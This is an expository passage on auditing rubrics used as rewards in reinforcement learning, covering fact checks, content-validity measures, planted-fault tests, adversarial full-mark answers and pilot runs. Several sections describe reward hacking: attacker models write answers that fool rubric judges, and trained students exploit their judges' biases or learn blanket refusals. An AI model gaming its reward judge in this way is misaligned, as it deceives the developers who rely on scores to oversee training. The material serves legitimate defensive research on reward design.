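Using a more faithful judge or adding up points differently does not remove a false criterion from the rubric, so someone has to find it before training begins. An audit compares the written rubric with the intended criterion. The simplest audit needs only the question, the rubric and a reader who knows the subject.

According to *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics as measuring instruments, most earlier work on rubric quality checks a single property, such as how much judges agree. The five-step procedure below combines advice from several research groups, none of which tested the steps together.

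### Five steps

The reader starts with the question alone and writes down in their own words what a good answer must do. Reading the rubric first makes this harder because its criteria influence what the reader thinks matters. For the question about summer, the note might say that the user wants to know the cause, and that a good answer names the tilt of the axis, explains that it brings steeper sunlight and longer days, and adds no false cause. Mehta and colleagues describe how rubric writers at Surge AI begin in the same way, after which a second expert reviews the rubric and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

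The next step is to check every factual claim against a source. Claims are easier to spot if the reader turns each criterion into a plain statement. Points for saying something usually imply that it is true, so the first summer criterion becomes "The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer". An astronomy textbook contradicts this for the northern hemisphere. The statement is true for the southern hemisphere, but distance does not cause summer there either. A deduction implies that a claim is false or irrelevant. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, gives the example of deducting points for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

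The source used to check a rubric should be independent of it. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, requires that a marker be able to verify each criterion against a reference document. This requirement catches criteria that nobody could check, but if the rubric's author copied an error from the reference, comparing the two will make the error look correct.

This step matters more under some scoring schemes. In *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a method for training medical models, the judge scores each criterion +1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the content is missing and −1 if the content is wrong, which includes contradicting the criterion. An answer that explicitly rejects distance as the cause would therefore probably lose a point under the distance criterion, where an ordinary rubric would only withhold one.

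The reader then looks for conflicts by checking whether one good answer could meet both criteria in each pair. The answer has to be good because a correct answer about the northern summer cannot meet the distance criterion, even though a wrong one could meet all three criteria in the summer rubric. That rubric has three pairs, while a typical finance rubric in *PRBench* has 16 criteria and so 120 pairs, though most need only a glance. The same comparison also reveals duplicate criteria. A rubric written for one question has less room for conflicts like those that stress tests found in OpenAI's Model Spec.

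To find what is missing, the reader checks that a criterion covers each requirement in the note from the first step. *FinProBench* requires at least one criterion for everything the task explicitly asks for. The note should also include what the user wants but did not say. The summer rubric gives no points for steeper sunlight or longer days, and deducts none for a false cause. Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria for frequent or high-risk errors. Zhu and colleagues instead add two general items to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness. A general item covers errors that nobody foresaw, but the judge then has to recognise them from its own knowledge.

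The weights come last, since a criterion that will be deleted doesn't need one. In *PRBench*, experts chose a level of importance in words before choosing a number. A critically important criterion, without which the answer fails, gets 8 to 10 points, an important one 4 to 7, and a slightly important one 1 to 3. Faults have three matching levels with negative points. On this scale, the criterion about tilt should get at least 8 points and the one about clarity at most 3, and the claim about distance should lose points.

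### Three measures

Aich and colleagues put numbers on the judgement of importance. They start from the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential to the task, and the ratio is

(essential votes − N/2) / (N/2)

It is +1 if every expert votes "essential", 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Suppose that five experts who know why summer is warm vote on the summer rubric:

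| Criterion | Points | Essential votes | Content validity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 | 0 | (0 − 2.5) / 2.5 = −1 |
| Tilt | 3 | 5 | (5 − 2.5) / 2.5 = +1 |
| Clarity | 2 | 1 | (1 − 2.5) / 2.5 = −0.6 |

*Ordering calibration* is the rank correlation between the points and these ratios. The points put distance first, tilt second and clarity third, while the ratios put tilt first, clarity second and distance third. Distance is two places out and the other two are one place out each, so the correlation is

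1 − 6 × (2² + 1² + 1²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = −0.5

Aich and colleagues used this statistic to find the expert rubrics with backwards weights, and the negative sign puts the summer rubric among them.

*Failure score retention* is the share of the score that an answer keeps after failing one core criterion (one with a positive ratio). Tilt is the only core criterion here, so an answer that omits it but meets the other two criteria keeps 7 of the 10 points, or 70 per cent. Core criteria account for the remaining 30 per cent of the points.

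If the author deletes the distance criterion and moves its points to the tilt criterion, the correlation becomes +1 and an answer that omits the tilt scores only 20 per cent.

Retention depends heavily on the length of the rubric. An answer that fails one of 20 equally weighted criteria keeps 95 per cent of the score, however sound the rubric is. The 60 expert rubrics that Aich and colleagues measured had an average retention of 95 per cent, which looks worse than the summer rubric's 70 per cent, even though the summer rubric contains a false criterion. The measure is therefore better for comparing two versions of one rubric than for comparing different rubrics.

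The content validity ratio also does not distinguish a false criterion from an optional one. A point for mentioning the solstices might get no essential votes either, yet it would do little harm, so the experts' votes can't replace the fact check. Chance also affects the vote. If experts in general were evenly divided over a criterion, a random panel of five would split 4–1 or 5–0 one way or the other 37.5 per cent of the time.

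### A test with planted faults

Aich and colleagues also tested whether such measurements can identify faults in the wording. They planted eight of their nine failure modes, one at a time, in the 60 expert rubrics, which produced 720 damaged versions. A program deleted criteria to create gaps, and a language model rewrote or merged criteria for the other modes, for example so that a keyword or a minimum length was enough to earn the points.

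The researchers took 17 measurements of each rubric, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria, their relevance to the task and the overlap between them. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the planted fault from these measurements, and always tested it on a task excluded from its training. It identified the fault in 75.0 per cent of 480 damaged rubrics, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. A frontier model that read the rubrics directly identified the fault 56.7 per cent of the time, but it recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

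The content validity ratio fell furthest when the criteria became hackable, rigid or misaligned. GPT-5.5 did the original scoring, but the effect did not depend on it, since a panel of three models from Anthropic and Google repeated the scoring for these three types of damage and found drops of similar size. When the researchers raised the share of damaged criteria in 15 of the rubrics from about a quarter to about three quarters, the ratio fell further. A low ratio can therefore indicate both that a rubric is flawed and how much of it is affected.

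The ninth mode, miscalibrated weighting, needed a separate test because it doesn't change a rubric's wording. The researchers moved points from core criteria to the others in 35 rubrics. Sixteen of the 17 measurements did not change, so the measures of weighting are necessary.

| Share of points to be moved | Ordering calibration | Points on core criteria | Failure score retention |
|---|---|---|---|
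| None | +0.19 | 72% | 95.6% |
| 25% | −0.52 | 47% | 97.4% |
| 50% | −0.56 | 25% | 98.8% |
| 75% | −0.56 | 8% | 99.6% |

Ordering calibration turns negative at the first step and then hardly changes, so it shows that the priorities are reversed but not how badly. The share of points on core criteria tracks how much weight was moved. The test is partly circular, because the panel's votes both decided which criteria counted as core and went into the measures. It confirms that the measures respond to a change in weights, but not that the panel was right about what is essential.

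### Why a real audit is harder

The classifier used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original, which an auditor doesn't have. Not having the original matters most when criteria are missing, because the remaining criteria looked as sound as before. The clearest sign was that the damaged version had on average 7.3 fewer criteria than its original, but an auditor doesn't know how many there should be. The frontier model had no original either, and it could also answer that nothing was wrong. Its task was therefore harder than the classifier's, so the gap between 75.0 and 56.7 per cent overstates the advantage of the measurements.

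About a fifth of the undamaged rubrics that the researchers could score already had backwards weights. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same taxonomy with eight modes, expert annotators examined a different collection. They labelled 63 per cent of the human-written rubrics as misaligned or rigid and 47 per cent as missing a criterion. For machine-written rubrics the figures were 20 and 37 per cent, but 87 per cent contained subjective language. Some of the frontier model's apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct. Even so, a model that flags four rubrics out of five is little help in choosing which to repair.

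Real faults also differ from planted ones in how easy they are to recognise. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the taxonomy and compared its labels for 50 rubrics with the experts', using the F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of fault labels that are correct. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 for subjective language, but that fault is so common that labelling every rubric subjective would also score well. Its 0.75 for misaligned or rigid criteria is more impressive, since other automatic signals reached only about 0.55. It scored 0 for hackability because it did not correctly identify any cases.

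A rubric's average relevance can also rise when the rubric gets worse. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria into bundles, the average went up, because a bundled criterion touches more of the task. Suppose a reader rates the relevance of a criterion about tilt at 1.0 and one about clarity at 0.4, an average of 0.7. A single criterion that requires both might get 1.0, although the judge can no longer give credit for one without the other. A developer who trained a model to write rubrics with high average relevance would probably get bundled criteria. Aich and colleagues advise reporting the number of criteria beside the average.

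GPT-5.5 again simulated the experts, and the instructions for the five differed only in a one-line profile that did not draw on the rubric. A simulated medical director and documentation auditor may well focus on different parts of a task, but they share the same knowledge and gaps because one model plays both. Three models repeated the scoring, which makes an accident of one model less likely but does not rule out an error that all the models share. Aich and colleagues do not report a comparison with human panels.

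The summer rubric shows how much a shared misconception could distort the result. Suppose all five experts believe that distance causes summer. They give distance five essential votes, tilt one and clarity none:

| Measure | Informed panel | Mistaken panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering calibration | −0.5 | +1 |
| Points on core criteria | 30% | 50% |
| Failure score retention | 70% | 50% |

Every measure is better with the mistaken panel, and the order of the weights appears perfect. The planted faults give no direct evidence about this kind of error. The misaligned versions could contain either false assumptions or criteria for something the user had not requested, and the results do not distinguish between the two.

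### How well do human experts agree?

For *PRBench*, 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote questions and rubrics, and a second expert reviewed and edited each one. An independent expert then marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree". Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9 per cent agreement on validity. That is high, but rubrics average 17.6 criteria, so at this rate each still has about one disputed criterion after two experts have worked on it. The figure also covers only the criteria in the rubric, and an expert who agrees with all of them may not notice that one is missing.

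Zhu and colleagues had two medical experts rate 272 machine-written criteria for 17 questions, without telling them which method had produced each one. Half came from a single model, and one expert judged 86.8 per cent of these clinically relevant, the other 86.0 per cent. The other half had passed a stricter selection process, and each expert judged 99.3 per cent of them relevant. Almost all the criteria in both halves were medically valid, so in this small sample the experts found far more irrelevant criteria than false ones. Their similar totals suggest that they applied similar standards, though they could have objected to different criteria.

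Agreement is lower when experts have to diagnose a fault. The three annotators in Qi and colleagues' study gave the same label in 87 per cent of comparisons. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64. They agreed least often on whether a rubric was misaligned or rigid (80 per cent of comparisons), because they differed over when a rubric becomes too strict. On two collections of machine-written rubrics, judges disagreed with human preferences slightly more often when the rubric had more of these faults (a correlation of 0.16).

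Agreement about how to apply a criterion is a separate matter. Two experts who marked the same answers with *PRBench* rubrics agreed with a kappa of 0.59. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, three experts and three language models each judged 4,052 pairs of criterion and report. The experts were unanimous on 83 per cent of the pairs where the models were unanimous, and on 40 per cent of the rest. The benchmark uses unanimity among the models to decide which criteria to keep. This selects criteria that people apply consistently, but the distance criterion would easily pass this test.

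None of these studies planted a false criterion among true ones to see how many experts would catch it. The 93.9 per cent for *PRBench* doesn't measure how often experts catch errors, because an expert who overlooked one would have marked "agree".

### Screening before training

Zhu and colleagues' stricter selection process used models to audit criteria by reading them. Three models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removed those with factual errors, contradictions or conflicts with the reference answer, and grouped the rest by meaning. The process kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed some version of it.

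The researchers then trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,166 questions, using either the screened criteria or those of a single model. On HealthBench-Hard, the copy trained on the screened criteria scored 32.7, and the best of the three others scored 26.0. Its average over six medical tests was slightly higher, at 49.3 against 48.9. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 45.3, while the others scored between 80.6 and 82.8. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the drop. Each condition had only one training run, so part of any of these differences may be due to chance.

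Requiring unanimous support can discard a good criterion that only one model thought of. It also doesn't protect against an error that all three models share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth model's check for factual errors would then be the only safeguard.

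## How can a rubric be audited by trying it on answers?

Scoring answers with a rubric shows what it would reward, whether the fault lies in a fact, a weight or something the author left out. When an auditor scores one right and one wrong answer with the summer rubric, the wrong one gets 1.0 and the right one 0.5, so the auditor can see the problem without first noticing that the rubric's claim about distance is false. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

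### Answers of known quality

The simplest test is to check whether the rubric ranks answers in the same order as an expert who has already graded them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Vanguard, an investment company, where researchers were training a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the search then found documents that answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as preserving what the user wanted to know (weight 0.35) and producing a clean query (0.15). Before training with the rubric, they required it to score strong rewrites above weak ones, as the experts had.

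They give no figure for how closely grades given with the rubric matched the experts' grades. They describe the experts' grades as held out, but the same sample supplied the explanations behind the rubric and the examples in the judge's prompt. A rubric will do well on the answers its author worked from, so this test needs graded answers that the author has not seen.

A hundred pairs of answers are informative when a single rubric covers every question, as it did here. If the rubric ordered all 100 pairs correctly, it would probably reverse fewer than 3 per cent of pairs in general, because a rubric that reversed 3 per cent would make at least one error in 100 pairs 95 per cent of the time. When each question has its own rubric, 100 pairs test only 100 rubrics, so the developer needs a right and a wrong answer for every question. A language model could make the wrong answer by introducing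 errors into a reference answer, provided that the reference is correct.

This test catches any fault that reverses the order of the chosen answers. It misses faults that only other answers would expose.

### Bad answers that earn full marks

A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. It would correctly rank "Paris" above "Lyon", but it would also give full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce RubricArmor, a system that looks for such answers before training.

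RubricArmor alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it. One language model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, and states what is wrong with it. A judge confirms that the answer earns full marks. Another model, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. It stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

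Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was already known. The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model writes the rubric from the question alone | 70.1 |
| It then describes possible faults and repairs them, without writing answers | 71.7 |
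| It then writes answers that meet the rubric, with no deliberate fault | 72.8 |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1 |

The best competing method reached 74.0. Describing faults without writing answers, which resembles an audit by reading, helped only a little. On one of the nine sets it lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent, perhaps because the model repaired faults that did not exist and so penalised good answers. The full method did more than lengthen the rubrics, since on one benchmark the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

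The researchers then trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 real user questions. The models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the size of their advantage varied considerably. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smallest model's win rate after correction for length was 24.3 per cent, against 18.2 per cent with unrepaired rubrics. For the strongest model, the figures were 42.4 and 41.7 per cent. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and the results have no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

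The attack would expose the false criterion in the summer rubric at once, because every answer with full marks names distance as the cause. But the model that checks the fault has to identify that cause as wrong. In RubricArmor, a single model does every job except judging, so a misconception in that model could go uncorrected throughout the procedure. A repair can also leave the faulty criterion in place. Suppose the repair model adds a criterion against naming distance but keeps the 5 points for naming it. The bad answer would lose a mark, as the system requires, but the rubric would contradict itself unless the reviewing model rejected the repair.

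RubricArmor looks only for false acceptances, so it can miss criteria that wrongly penalize good answers. For example, if a criterion requires a particular software library, good answers that use another library lose points, but the attack finds nothing if every answer with full marks is excellent.

### Measuring how easily a rubric is fooled

*PReMISE* turns the same kind of attack into a measurement. It concerns rubrics that apply to many questions, such as one that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. A judge with that rubric might give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. The measure is

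verified fool rate = attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a checker confirms / all attacks

The attacking model made 500 attempts on each criterion. The checker, another model, labelled the high-scoring answers as genuine or exploiting, and was not given the attacker's strategy or the judge's score. For rubrics that the researchers had derived from human preferences, 46.4 per cent of attacks succeeded.

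A repair model then edited the criteria, for example by stating when a criterion applies, listing things that should earn no credit or capping the score. The researchers accepted an edit only if it reduced successful attacks and did not lower agreement between different judges by more than a set tolerance. This lowered the rate of successful attacks to 36.0 per cent, while agreement hardly changed (from 0.531 to 0.519). When they ignored agreement, the rate fell to 29.9 per cent and agreement to 0.488.

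The checker also makes mistakes. At least two of three human annotators confirmed 72.7 per cent of the answers it labelled as exploits. If that share held for all such answers, the rates before and after repair would be nearer 34 and 26 per cent. The researchers call the verified fool rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more exploits, but the checker's false alarms inflate the rate.

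Agreement among judges was a poor indicator of this weakness. Of the six rubric sources in the study, the one with the lowest agreement (0.319) also had the lowest fool rate (29.7 per cent), while the one with the second-highest agreement (0.558) had the highest fool rate (51.7 per cent).

The repairs did not make the judge agree more often with people about ordinary answers. On pairs with a known human preference, its accuracy was 65.0 per cent before the repairs and 64.9 per cent after, presumably because ordinary answers seldom exploit a rubric. A model in training is more likely to produce answers that do, because they earn it more reward, but the researchers did not train one.

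### Differences between ordinary attempts

In RubricCraft, Hasanbeig and colleagues recommend a procedure that needs no attacker. Several different models attempt the task, and a judge applies every criterion to every attempt, citing its evidence. Another model looks for criteria that apparently good attempts fail, and for differences between attempts that no criterion records. It then edits the rubric, and the judge rescores the same attempts, so that new attempts can't be the reason a score changes.

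In the main spreadsheet experiment, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5 per cent of 312 wrong workbooks, compared with 42.6 per cent for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task alone. This run used only one attempt at a time, so there were no attempts to compare with each other. Repairing the rubrics made almost no difference. On one model's workbooks, the first drafts passed 32.7 per cent of the wrong ones and the repaired rubrics passed 32.1 per cent. The improvement over the task-only rubrics came from a better writing procedure and from showing the rubric writer how the finished workbook differed from the original.

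The researchers also repaired the first drafts using attempts by three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. This changed 29 of 259 rubrics. Repair with a single attempt had changed 30, but only 9 rubrics were changed both times, so the varied attempts exposed different faults. In the audit that found errors in 11 finished workbooks, the AI agents also judged that 11 of the 19 repairs made the rubric better, 4 made it worse and 4 did neither.

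Some rubrics got worse by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. On the tasks where only the varied attempts led to a repair, the share of one model's wrong workbooks that passed rose from 11 to 61 per cent. That figure overstates the harm, because some reference workbooks were wrong and the repaired rubrics correctly departed from them. The increase is still a reason for a person to decide which is right when the attempts and the rubric disagree. On the question about summer, three correct attempts would draw attention to the distance criterion by all failing it, but three attempts that shared the misconception would all pass.

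The judge also needs to see the answer as a user would. The workbooks in the experiment contained formulas without their calculated results. When the researchers recalculated the workbooks before marking, the judge passed about a third fewer wrong ones using RubricCraft's rubrics. An auditor who skipped this step might have blamed the rubric for the judge's errors.

The single-attempt procedure used an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens (units of text of about a word or less) per task. That is practical for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, but much less so for a training set with tens of thousands of rubrics.

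### Pairs that differ in one criterion

An auditor can test a single suspect criterion. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes an answer that meets the whole rubric, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only that criterion. Another model compares the two answers without the rubric. If it does not prefer the version that meets the criterion, the criterion is probably not improving answers.

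To test whether this works better than reading the rubrics, the researchers had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to each standard rubric. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric, either from the text of both rubrics or from a pair of answers. The table gives the percentage they got right on three collections.

| Collection | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answers | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, text | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answers |
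|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72 | 84 | 36 | 77 |
| HealthBench | 40 | 91 | 15 | 76 |
| ResearchQA | 38 | 73 | 34 | 65 |

The models were right less than half the time in five of the six cases when they read the rubrics. The extra criterion probably made the damaged rubric look more thorough. The models did better in every case when they compared answers, but they still missed 9 to 35 per cent of the harmful criteria. The experiment does not show how people would have done.

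The pair can mislead when the edit removes too much. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing both steps leaves only "29", which looks worse than the original, so the criterion seems useful. They therefore add a second pair, built in the other direction. The model writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion, such as one that rules out 21 and 27 in a single step because both are divisible by 3. It then edits this answer to meet the criterion. The edit doesn't improve the answer, so the criterion is unnecessary. A criterion enters the rubric only if meeting it improves the answer in both pairs.

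The method assumes, as a simplification, that the trained student meets every criterion and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. If this holds, comparing the original model's answers that satisfy each rubric gives the same result as training a student on each rubric and comparing the students. But real students often meet only some of the criteria, and no answer can satisfy a rubric that contradicts itself. Repeated failure to write an answer that earns full marks is therefore a useful warning of a contradiction.

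### Rejected answers, by kind of question

The tests so far examine one rubric or criterion at a time, but an error that affects a whole kind of question shows up only across many questions. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the student learned to refuse such questions in general.

A random spot check would probably not have revealed the problem. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of the 750 training questions, chosen at random. The probability that none of the 50 is among the twelve is

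(738/750) × (737/749) × … × (689/701) ≈ 0.43

The sample would contain exactly one of them another 38 per cent of the time, and a single rejected answer looks like an isolated mistake. The auditor would need to check about 165 questions for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the twelve.

The auditor can solve this problem by sorting the questions into kinds and then checking a few right answers from each. Any five of the twelve would include at least four rejections, which would be hard to overlook.

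The hard part is choosing the kinds. An auditor who sorted the questions by their wording would group the twelve with all the other questions about capitals. If there were 60 questions about capitals in all, a sample of five would contain only one of the twelve on average. When the right answers are already on file, having the judge score all of them is safer, and it costs much less than paying a person to do it. The auditor then reads only the rejected answers and looks for what they have in common.

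Some patterns will arise by chance. A strict judge that rejected 60 per cent of right answers at random would reject at least 11 out of 12 right answers in about 2 per cent of the kinds of question tested. With 50 kinds, the auditor should expect about one false alarm. Testing the judge on new questions of the suspected kind will show whether the pattern is real.

The auditor can count failures separately for each criterion in a rubric. If a model wrote a separate rubric for each question, the same mistakes may still recur across rubrics. For example, right answers about chest pain might keep losing points because the rubrics demand a definite diagnosis. This test catches false rejections, which the search for full-mark answers misses. Counting accepted wrong answers by kind would catch the opposite error.

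### Rankings with and without the rubric

An auditor can also have one or more judges compare pairs of answers with the rubric and again without it. Mahmoud and colleagues made this comparison after training, but it works equally well on answers from the untrained student. The auditor can then read the pairs for which the verdict reversed. A reversal does not prove that the rubric is wrong, since an expert may have written it to correct the judge's preferences.

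Human preferences can replace the comparison made without the rubric. *PReMISE* describes scoring pairs of answers on each criterion and counting how often the answer that people preferred scores higher. A criterion such as length may give the two answers different scores in many pairs, but score the preferred one higher only about half the time. After the researchers dropped criteria like this, the judge's accuracy on new pairs rose from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent. With the smallest of their three judges, however, the improved rubrics still did worse than no rubric.

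The rubric that Sodhi and colleagues extracted from ordinary users' choices showed that people's preferences can be mistaken. *PReMISE* also leaves out rules that are meant to override preferences, such as safety limits.

Comparisons made before training can also miss errors because the untrained student may not yet write the kind of answer that the rubric overvalues. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the rankings reversed when one of the two answers came from a student that had trained on the rubrics. A developer has to train on a small scale to see such answers in advance.

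### A short pilot run

In a pilot run, the developer trains the student briefly on some of the questions, and people or judges who do not see the rubric compare its answers with those it gave before training. If the rubric score rises but these comparisons show no improvement or a decline, the developer should stop and read the answers.

Bansal and colleagues used this kind of evaluation after a full training run. They trained one model with a reward for finding the right documents and others with the rubric added, keeping everything else the same. Another model answered the questions using the documents found. Two judges from different model families rated the answers from 1 to 10, using a reference answer but no rubric. The average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.7432 without the rubric and up to 0.7554 with it. The share of questions with the right document in the first three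 results rose from 71.9 to 74.0 per cent.

The gain is small, and each figure appears to come from a single run, but both judges rated every model trained with the rubric above the one trained without it. That control run is worth copying in a pilot, because without it a developer cannot tell the rubric's effect from that of training in general.

A pilot can be too short. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the student improved until step 200 and then declined, and Su's student began to exploit its judge after about 400 steps. A pilot of 100 steps would have missed both problems. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If the student names distance in 1 per cent of its answers and the question comes up three times, with eight answers each time, the error has a 21 per cent chance of appearing at all. The pilot should therefore include extra questions of any kind that looked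 suspect in earlier tests.

### Signals from inside training

Judging answers without the rubric is expensive, so researchers have looked for signals in the training process itself. Mahmoud and colleagues use the *self-internalization gap* as a signal for when to stop training. It compares the probabilities the student gives to its answers with and without the rubric in view. The gap is wide when the student needs to see the rubric to follow it, and narrows as the student learns to follow it without seeing it. When the gap stops narrowing, the student has probably stopped learning from the rubric.

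This measure cannot reveal that a rubric is false. Suppose the untrained student usually explains summer by the Earth's tilt, but names distance from the sun when shown the rubric. After training, it names distance in both cases. The gap has closed, as it would with a correct rubric, because the measure does not depend on what actually causes summer. Before training, a developer can still show the student the rubric and read its answers. This takes little compute and gives a preview of the answers the rubric rewards.

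Training logs can also help find errors in a rubric. Yang and colleagues cite *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for the finding that students exploit hidden biases in their judges. A log that records each criterion separately could show when a student picked up a new habit and which criterion rewarded it. Bansal and colleagues also track how much the scores vary within each group of answers, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal.

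None of these signs distinguishes a false criterion from a true one. The share of answers that meet the distance criterion would rise and the variation within groups would shrink, just as they do when a student learns something correct. A developer can use the logs to decide where to look, but someone who knows the subject still has to read the answers.

### Can a revised rubric undo what the student has learned?

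Some developers revise rubrics during training instead of finalizing them beforehand. Yang and colleagues describe one approach that derives new criteria by comparing the student model's current answers with reference answers, and another that trains the rubric writer alongside the student. They object that both approaches can respond only to behaviour the student has already shown. By then, training may have reinforced any error in that behaviour many times.

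In theory, correcting a rubric can completely undo the damage from training under a false one. If training penalizes the student for moving away from the original model, the best balance between reward and penalty depends only on the original model and the current rubric, so earlier training under a false rubric doesn't change it.

In practice, the student may never learn the correct answer, because GRPO can reinforce it only if the student produces it. Suppose the false criterion has led the student to name distance as the cause of summer in 98 per cent of its answers, and the developer then corrects the rubric. The chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent. The answers in such a group may all receive the same low score, in which case the student learns nothing from them about the cause of summer. When a correct answer does appear, it gets a large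 advantage, so recovery can be quick once it starts. But if the question comes up only three more times, the chance that no correct answer appears is about 62 per cent.

Yue and Vance found that students mostly tied a rewarded mistake to the question where they had learned it, so revising rubrics for later questions would probably leave earlier mistakes in place. To correct those, the developer would have to bring back the affected questions, add correct answers to their groups, or resume training from a version of the student saved before the error spread.
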